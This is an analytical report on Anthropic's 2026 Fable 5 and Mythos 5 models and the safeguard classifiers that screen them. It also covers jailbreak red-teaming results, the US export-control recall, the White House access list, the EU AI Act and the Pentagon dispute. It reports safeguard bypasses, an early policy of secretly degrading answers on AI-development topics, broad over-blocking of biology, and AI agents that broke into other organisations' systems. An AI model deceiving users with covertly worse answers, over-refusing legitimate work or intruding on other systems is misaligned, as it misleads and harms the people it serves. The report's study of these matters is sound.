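Opus 4.7 was the better model overall, yet it did no better than Opus 4.6 on the first two tests and almost never completed a Firefox exploit. A successful reduction would produce these results, but Opus 4.7 also got part of the way to an exploit about twice as often as Opus 4.6. Measuring how much the training contributed would require comparing Opus 4.7 with a version trained without the reduction. Any effect was gone in the next version, Opus 4.8, which completed the exploit in 8.8% of attempts. General progress in programming may be enough to bring the skill back.

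Opus 4.7 was more useful as practice for blocking requests. As thezvi explains, its safeguards sorted security questions into three groups. They blocked uses that are almost never innocent and legitimate uses that would do great damage in the wrong hands, but allowed common, lower-risk tasks. Security professionals could apply to a new Cyber Verification Program to have blocks lifted.

### What happens to a flagged request

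On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one new model as two products. Claude Fable 5 went on sale to everyone, with safeguard classifiers. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights, but Anthropic lifts some classifiers for users it has vetted. Members of Project Glasswing got it first, without the cybersecurity blocks. Selected biologists were to receive a version without the biology and chemistry blocks but with the cybersecurity blocks. For either product, customers pay $10 for every million tokens they send and $50 for every million the model writes, which is under half of what Mythos Preview cost.

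Suppose an engineer asks Fable 5 to write an exploit for a flaw in their company's own software, to find out how serious the flaw is. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, a probe that reads the model's internal activity screens all traffic. If the probe detects something suspicious, the conversation goes to a classifier trained on examples of harmful exchanges. The two results together determine whether the system blocks the request. If it does, Opus 4.8 answers instead on the Claude website and apps, and a notice shows the engineer which model replied. Software that calls Fable 5 directly gets a refusal and a reason by default, but its developer can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead.

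The engineer's honest purpose doesn't change the result, because the blocks are meant to cover dual-use work. The classifier evaluates only the request, and a user's identity affects access only through the list of vetted users.

Switching to a weaker model reduces the danger only if that model is much weaker at the task in question. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 completed the Firefox exploit in 88.4% of attempts, ten times as often as Opus 4.8. On CyberGym, however, Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* therefore overstated the difference by reporting that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Opus 4.8 fails much more often than Mythos 5 at the hardest requests, and it has its own safeguards.

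The switch may also happen partway through a task. Anthropic tested Fable 5's safeguards on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns.

In Anthropic's early data, the classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average includes everyone who used Fable 5 to write a website or summarise a contract, so it is a poor guide to how often the classifiers affect people whose work they cover. At launch, Anthropic had set Fable 5 to hand over most requests related to biology and chemistry, so the share of a virologist's sessions affected would have been closer to 100%.

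These limits went further than Anthropic's written thresholds required. The company placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its two risk tiers for hacking. It also judged that the model fell short of its threshold for replacing the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, though with much less confidence than for earlier models. In one exercise, six teams used Mythos 5 to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams of general biologists did better than all three teams with specialists in plant disease. Six teams are too few to prove much, but the company decided not to wait for stronger evidence. That was probably wise, though it meant the decision rested on the company's judgement rather than on a threshold outsiders could check.

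### Tests before the release

On June 2, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. On June 9, it described its safeguards as robust enough. The final tests may well have justified the change, but outsiders could not have known from the June 2 statement that it would come within a week.

The evidence was good, though less direct than the launch announcement suggested. In the announcement, Anthropic cited an outside competition that had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Anthropic explains in the system card that the public part of this competition, with about 100,000 attempts, used Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards. Contestants found two jailbreaks there, each of which worked for only one fairly simple task. A private competition on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000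 submissions, none of which succeeded. In both, contestants could not automate attacks in the usual way or rewind a conversation after a block.

Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could do both. It used a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual training to refuse, and had up to 400 turns to get the target model to complete a short hacking task. It succeeded on 57% of the tasks against Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards and 5% against Fable 5.

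Human experts got further. Within a few hours, testers at Britain's AI Security Institute had a jailbreak that made Fable 5 answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to carry out a whole one. They were still working on it when Anthropic released the model. Another group, Trajectory Labs, needed five days to adapt an earlier attack so that Opus 4.8, which had nearly the same safeguards, would exploit a flaw in Firefox.

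This is consistent with Anthropic's claims about its safeguards. Anthropic expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and hoped to notice and stop any jailbreak before people used it widely. The safety of Fable 5 therefore depends on monitoring users as well as blocking requests. It also depends on keeping the weights secret, since a thief could run the model without any classifiers. Anthropic thought a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights.

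### What the limits cost users

Watching users means keeping records of what they write. Anthropic began storing all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and from people who use the models through another company's service. It promised not to train new models on the data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. A law firm with confidential documents still had to trust those promises or use another model. The consultancy Forrester warned in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* that "safety monitoring" and "potential government visibility" had become adjacent concepts. Anthropic conceded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that the policy hurts its relations with customers.

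Biologists had a different complaint, that too many of their questions sent them to Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, calls the range of these questions "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) admits that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. It argues that dangerous biology questions are hard to separate from legitimate ones. To develop the blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, scientists isolated the parts of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure collapse, and someone planning harm could describe their work in the same terms.

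According to Anthropic, the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. Programmers and accountants gained from the earlier release. Biologists were no worse off than they would have been during a delay, but they fell behind everyone else, who had the better model in the meantime.

The least visible drawback was for organisations without access to Mythos. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Giving priority to such organisations is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it favours large suppliers. The first named partners were all American. The June group came from more than 15 countries, but most of the world's defenders were still without access.

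Small firms had good reason to want access. The AI Security Institute judged that Mythos 5 could attack small business networks with weak security once it was inside them. Such a firm benefits indirectly when Microsoft or Cisco repairs the products it uses, but those repairs don't fix problems with its own passwords and settings. A talented attacker might also obtain a comparable model elsewhere without having to apply for access.

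### Safety rules that also hold back competitors

Fable 5's classifiers cover two subjects in which Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest. The first is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to distill Claude to improve competing models in authoritarian countries. It argues that this is a safety risk because a copy could have nearly the same abilities and none of the safeguards. That is plausible, but Anthropic would also have good reason to stop distillation just to protect its sales.

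The other subject the classifiers look for is building advanced AI, including work such as preparing pretraining data or designing AI chips. Anthropic says it worries about speeding up developers whose systems carry similar risks without comparable safeguards, although it is unsure how serious this danger is. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, so the classifiers enforce a commercial rule as well as a safety one.

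At first, Fable 5 did this without telling the user. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how the system could alter a user's prompt or the model's internal workings to make its answers on these subjects worse. It also reports that the policy analyst Dean W. Ball called this "shockingly hostile" and that other researchers were just as angry. By June 11, Anthropic had changed the system card and the safeguard. Requests about building advanced AI now go to an Opus model and the user is notified, as with requests about hacking.

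The secrecy was worse than the restriction, because people can't contest a limit they don't know about. Someone who receives a deliberately bad answer may blame their own idea, while a notice would let them rephrase the question, complain, or use another company's model.

*Behold Mythos!* objects to the restriction even with a notice, and compares it to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to write programs that compete with its own. The comparison leaves out the possibility that the competing product is dangerous. But if danger were the whole reason for the restriction, Anthropic could let careful rivals apply for access. At the launch it announced trusted access for biologists and security teams, but nothing similar for AI developers.

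### How Anthropic loosened the limits

Anthropic had said from the start that the classifiers were too strict and that it would narrow them. On August 7 it introduced a retrained biology classifier, which cut biology requests going to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic expected the change to help mainly with everyday health questions, teaching and clinical work. Virology, toxicology and the design of molecules stayed blocked, so Fable 5 still could not be used for professional biology research or drug development. By then the weaker model was Opus 5, a more capable successor to Opus 4.8.

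Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that any user may now ask it to look for flaws in source code, which Fable 5 blocked. Writing exploits remained blocked, and the company kept a wider safety margin than for Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer interruptions over security. For businesses worried about privacy, the company introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* describes as a way to use the model without Anthropic retaining any data.

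Access to Mythos widened too. All of Anthropic's large-business customers could use Claude Security, a product in which Mythos 5.1 scans a customer's code and suggests repairs for a person to review. This is one answer to the problem of unequal access, because Anthropic needs to know less about users when the product limits what they can do with the model. On October 6, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three levels of access, and security teams can apply for the level that fits their work.

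Better classifiers explain part of this loosening, and customer pressure probably explains some of the rest. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that directs requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions.

Axios reports that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, also gives unrestricted access to its models with strong hacking skills only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. Because two competitors chose the same arrangement, it is harder to dismiss as one company's marketing. It also leaves a rejected applicant with few good alternatives. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model open to the public in June, completed 34% of the possible steps towards an exploit on ExploitBench, compared with 40% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for Mythos 5.

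### Whether the developer should decide

A developer knows its model better than anyone else. Anthropic had measured Mythos Preview's hacking skill before the public knew the model existed, and the probe that screens Fable 5's traffic requires access to the model's internal activity. The company can also act quickly. It started a restricted programme on the day it announced Mythos Preview, and it dropped the secret limit on AI research within two days of protests. Some outsiders thought it was right to restrict Mythos Preview, including the software developer Simon Willison, who wrote *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026).

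Anthropic can know its model well without knowing whom to trust with it. Deciding whether a power company in one country should get Mythos before a hospital in another means judging whose safety matters most, and Anthropic has no special expertise in that. Nobody elected it to make that judgment, and applicants it rejects can appeal only to Anthropic.

Commercial interest complicates the decision in both directions. According to *Behold Mythos!*, some observers suspect that the talk of danger is partly a way to advertise a powerful product. The pressure to loosen the limits seems more worrying. Some customers who found the classifiers too strict complained, and some left. But the people who would be harmed if the classifiers were too weak are mostly not customers, and they may never learn which model an attacker used. Competition will therefore probably correct excessive caution much faster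 than excessive risk.

Anthropic wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. It wrote this while protesting the June 12 order that took both models off the market until the US government reversed it. In April, Anthropic had suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and the public sector, might be the best home for work like Project Glasswing. In October, it moved the project's members into its own verification programme.

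## The US government's recall of two models and its list of approved users

Ten days before the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, President Donald Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for vetting such models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, June 2, 2026), was a compromise. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had postponed a signing ceremony over concerns that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). An earlier draft had asked developers for 90 days of early access to their models, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), but the final version asks for no more than 30.

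Under the order, agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, then decides how well a model must do to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it early. The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer, although news reports described the period as a wait before public release.

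The order rules out any compulsory licence for releasing a model. It covers only hacking, not a model's ability to help with biological weapons. Agencies had 60 days to work out the details, so the process was not ready when Anthropic released its two models on June 9.

### The order of June 12

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried in News Times, quotes the central passage. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The rule applied immediately and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over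 AI Models*.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main backers, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Politico reported that officials had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. That night, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

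### How export law reached a hosted model

Export controls mainly cover goods and technical knowledge that leave the country. Someone who uses Fable 5 receives its answers but never its weights, so it is unclear whether anything besides those answers leaves the country.

The Commerce Department probably relied on its deemed-export rule. Lawfare, a national security law website, explains that export controls cover intangible technology as well as goods, and that giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Under this rule, an American firm that shows restricted chip designs to a Chinese engineer in California has exported them to China. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes how the department extended this idea by treating access to a model's abilities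 like access to controlled knowledge.

New controls usually go through public comment, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department send a company an "is informed" letter, which requires it to apply for licences immediately. The department has often sent such letters to firms that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, another legal site. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the June order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

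The government did not publish the letter or its legal basis. Members of Congress wrote to the department on June 18 that they understood the government's letter to rely on section 744.22(b) of the export regulations (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). That section deals with military-intelligence users in certain countries, which matches the reason Lutnick gave.

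Lawyers disagreed about whether the theory works. Lawfare considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog raises the question of what exactly Anthropic was exporting. The models' answers clearly reach users, so the department could have tried to control answers that contain restricted technology. But Lutnick's letter named the models and did not identify any such answers. If the department was worried about answers the models might give in future, it was controlling potential access, which it had previously said does not count as releasing technology. In principle, it could have put the models on its list of controlled items instead. It lifted the controls after 18 days, which left the legal question open.

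The rule was about foreigners, but it also shut out Americans because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order gave it no time to build one. An email address and a US payment card do not show that someone is a citizen. Even a passport would not always show whether someone was allowed access, since export rules treat permanent residents like citizens.

Many people also use Claude without logging in. Greenberg Traurig warned its clients to look for internal tools, sales platforms and AI agents that send requests to Claude automatically. Some of these switch to the newest model by default. An American company could therefore have broken the rule because one foreign programmer used its coding software. Criminal charges were possible, so Anthropic had little choice but to shut everything down.

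*The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as shipments of equipment with serial numbers. This is a good argument about downloadable weights but a weaker one about hosted models. Anthropic's servers were a chokepoint, which is why both models were offline within hours. The difficulty was in allowing some people to use the models while blocking others.

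### The case for the order and the case against it

According to Freifeld's report for Reuters, Lutnick told Anthropic there was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The concern was reasonable, given Mythos 5's hacking ability and the partial jailbreaks of Fable 5 that British testers had found. The government may also have had intelligence it could not share.

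The evidence made public was weak. Anthropic said officials had given it only a spoken account of the problem. It later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same software flaws as Fable 5. Every model tested, including some much weaker ones, could reproduce the single demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report. If these results are right, a Chinese intelligence service could have got the same help from a Chinese model.

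Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but others agreed. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the order, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

The order also fitted the risk badly. If the problem was that people could get past Fable 5's safeguards, an American criminal was as dangerous as a foreign one, but the order targeted only foreigners. Mythos 5's vetted users had no cybersecurity blocks to get past. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean W. Ball, who found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced AI chips to China would stop the British from using American models.

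Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. The security researcher Peter Girnus argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it. His argument helps explain why officials were alarmed, but it does little to justify the order. Anthropic had warned about skills that only Mythos-class models have, and by its account Amazon's report did not reveal any of those skills.

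Anthropic objected mainly that the order did not follow the kind of transparent, statutory process the company had said it would accept. It also argued that no company's safeguards are perfect, so if the government recalled every model with one narrow weakness, nearly all new releases would stop.

The order had a basis in statute if Commerce relied on the 2018 act, but there was no published test that a model could pass or fail. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and had not needed to.

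Because there was no test, it was hard to rule out political motives. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a separate dispute, and some people in the industry saw the June order as further punishment. They may have been wrong, but the government had published nothing to show that they were.

### How Anthropic got its models back

Officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns, according to people cited in Fortune (2026). On June 26, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*,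 2026). Fable 5 remained under the original controls (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes sense if officials trusted a list of known users more than a classifier. Access now depended more on a user's employer than on their nationality, so a foreign engineer at a listed company could use Mythos 5, while an American at an unlisted one could not.

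On June 30, the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Anthropic had worked with the government on a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, researchers at the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

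The new classifier also interrupted more harmless programming work. Other models could already do what it blocked, so it probably inconvenienced many more programmers than attackers. Two months later, Anthropic let anyone use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, which was most of what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report.

According to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that he was lifting the restrictions after Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, among other things. In its announcement, Anthropic promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, computing power for official tests, and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks. The June 2 order had presented early access as voluntary, but Anthropic was now offering it as part of getting two products back on sale.

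Anthropic also pointed out that governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak is serious enough to act on, and it began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Their proposed scale rates a jailbreak on four measures: how far it takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the June case would have scored very low on the first measure. The scale needs outside scrutiny because the companies it applies to are writing it, but it would at least give officials and developers specific criteria to debate.

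### GPT-5.6 Sol and the approved list

On June 26, the day Lutnick sent his second letter, OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. There were about 20, and OpenAI did not name them. The company said the model was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not cross OpenAI's own risk threshold. But it admitted that the model could pose unforeseen risks, especially when combined with other tools.

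The administration had asked for this restriction but had not ordered it. OpenAI described the arrangement as temporary and said it should not become the usual way to release models. It is unclear how free the company was to refuse, since its main rival had just lost two products for two weeks and the government could presumably have used the same law against OpenAI's products. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that political appointees were deciding who got access, company by company, without any law or oversight.

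In July, CNBC reported that the administration was now choosing who could use the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the story, which relied on two people familiar with the matter. Anthropic had previously chosen the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had run a similar programme called Daybreak. According to the story, both lists now needed government approval through a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House disputed this and said participation was voluntary.

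The two accounts can be reconciled. The June 2 order forbids compulsory approval of releases but invites officials to help choose the early users. A developer could therefore be legally free to release a model but still find it unwise to give it to a partner that officials had rejected. Whether this arrangement counts as voluntary depends on what happens to a developer that includes a rejected partner anyway, and no company seems to have tried.

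By September, people outside the government still could not see how the list worked. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* says a place on it may be one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. On September 9, 28 organisations, including the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the framework for reviewing models. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), accepts that some parts may need to stay secret but argues that a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller developers and open-source projects at a disadvantage.

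It makes sense to keep the tests secret, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them. That reason does not apply to the rules for choosing trusted partners. A hospital or small security firm that wants to join needs to know what it has to show, and publishing the rules would not help anyone attack a power grid.

Secrecy also makes favouritism difficult to disprove. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a political committee aligned with Trump in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). OpenAI still faced restrictions on Sol. But a company left off the list, or an OpenAI rival whose partners were left off, would have no way to check whether money or politics had influenced the decision.

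### The September accord and the present arrangement

The administration next addressed how companies supervise their own models. On September 29, after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

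*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees everyone involved. Trump compared the agreement to a constitution and called it morally binding. It creates no new legal requirements, and he said AI companies should police themselves.

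A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the accord. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and one of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, a Pentagon official who has publicly attacked Anthropic. The task force adopted its charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), and agreed on dates with the companies on December 3.

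By December 31, 2026, each company is to have a team monitoring model safety, an external auditor under contract, and a published timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards and will aim to hold the board committee's first meeting. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that these pledges are still voluntary and that nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish. Meeting the December deadline therefore won't show that a company's models are safe.

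The accord does not settle who may use a model. As of early December 2026, developers decide when to release a model to the public and what safeguards it needs. They can submit it to the government beforehand, and officials then help choose who gets early access. Companies also do their own vetting of users who want fewer safeguards, as Anthropic does in its Cyber Verification Program. The June 30 withdrawal does not prevent the Commerce Department from sending another letter, so a developer's decision holds only as long as the government does not object.

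### The European Union's statutory route

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission, the EU's executive body, the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine the companies that provide them. The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2, 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations), though the company can argue that its model is an exception. Computation is a crude measure of danger, but developers can calculate it before training begins, unlike the result of a classified hacking test.

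The Commission normally starts by asking a company for documents. If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can examine the model or appoint independent experts to do so. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a danger. The Commission may then discuss the problem with the company and make any commitments the company offers binding. If that fails, it can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

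| | US order of June 12 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | "Unacceptable" risk of use by foreign military intelligence, with no published test | Published duties; recall where "necessary and appropriate" |
| Evidence | A report that the government did not publish | Company documents and the Commission's own evaluation |
| Notice | None; the order applied the same day | Written grounds and normally at least ten working days to respond |
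| Appeal | Licence applications and talks with officials | The EU's courts |

The difference is smallest in the criterion for a recall. "Necessary and appropriate" gives the Commission wide discretion, and a company could not tell from the Act in advance which jailbreaks would lead to a recall. The Act uses stricter wording, a "serious and substantiated concern" following an evaluation, for demands that a company reduce a risk, but does not repeat it for recalls.

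The EU and the United States differ most on appeals. A company can ask the EU's courts to annul a Commission decision, and the courts can cancel or reduce a fine. In the United States, the 2018 act exempts most export-control decisions from the law that usually governs court review of agency decisions. Trump's June 2 order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a company kept off the list of trusted partners cannot sue officials under it.

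The European procedure is also slower. Under its ordinary timetable, Anthropic would have had ten working days from June 12 to answer the complaint, and its customers would have kept using both models during that time. The period would have ended on June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. Little harm would have followed, since weaker models could do the same things. But two weeks would have been far too long if a jailbreak had really given strangers Mythos 5's full abilities. In urgent cases, the Act lets the Commission act before hearing the company, as long as it hears the company soon afterwards.

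A restriction under the Act would also have been easier to apply selectively. It would apply to what a company offers on the European market, and companies already separate customers by country for tax and billing. Anthropic could have switched off Fable 5 in France without checking the citizenship of users in the United States.

Neither system offers much to the people who use the models. A British hospital that lost access to Mythos 5 on June 12 had no part in the talks in Washington. A German hospital would have no automatic say if the Commission withdrew a model it relied on. Both would have to hope that the developer argued their case, though its interests might be quite different from theirs.

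## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to lift restrictions, and Anthropic refused. The dispute began months before the Commerce Department's June order, which restricted who could use Anthropic's models.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. They got their own version, Claude Gov, in March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), an appeals court ruling on the dispute, gives an example of lethal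 autonomous warfare in which Claude identifies a target, decides that the conditions for an attack are met, and launches the weapon.

### "All lawful uses"

In autumn 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very serious. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written to deal with what AI makes possible. It also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended.

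On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Other suppliers seem to have objected less than Anthropic. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company's concerns were "understandable" but that many other vendors had never raised them. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal around the time Anthropic's talks collapsed. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. The memo is poor evidence of what OpenAI agreed to, because Amodei's company was a rival that had just lost the Pentagon's business.

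Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that the military can't do without it. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

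### Which limits a customer can remove

Anthropic limits Claude in three ways, which leave the customer different amounts of power. The two disputed restrictions were contract terms. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce them. The Pentagon could not lawfully cancel the terms on its own, but it could have broken them without Anthropic finding out.

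Anthropic also trains limits into Claude, such as refusing to help make biological or nuclear weapons. Unlike users of open-weight models, the Pentagon needed the developer to undo such training, because changing Claude's behaviour meant training a new version. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a similar problem in 2025. The commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and the agency needed help from Anthropic and its partners to get the model working properly.

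The third kind of limit is monitoring. On Claude Gov, the monitor only recorded a risk score for each request. Unlike the safeguards on the commercial version, it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

Anthropic was therefore defending the weakest of its three kinds of limit. It had much more control over how it trained the next version of Claude, and the appeals court later relied on that fact.

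### What the designations do

Armed forces buy a lot of technology that they cannot fully inspect. A hostile supplier might, for instance, hide a flaw in a router that lets it spy on a network or shut the network down. When the defense secretary designates a supplier as a supply chain risk, the Pentagon can exclude it from contracts and bar contractors from using it in their Pentagon work. Anthropic was the first American company to be designated, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the designation on March 3 under two separate laws.

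| | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might interfere | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Kind of interference | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, taking data or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
| Court that heard the case | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
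| Ruling | Set aside on August 27, 2026 | Upheld on September 25, 2026 |

Under both laws, the secretary must first determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The 2018 law also gives the supplier a right to notice and a chance to respond beforehand, unless the matter is urgent.

Hegseth's announcement went much further than the designation that followed. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a legal update, reports that the Justice Department later told the California court that, under the 2010 law, contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and even to write software for a national security system if they used it under a general licence. That second exception is strange if the fear was sabotage, because code written by a sabotaged model could also be dangerous.

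By then, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns about the announcement. The company estimated that the full set of restrictions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on August 27. She found that they were unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had led the negotiations. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government stopped defending the claim. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings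 are opaque.

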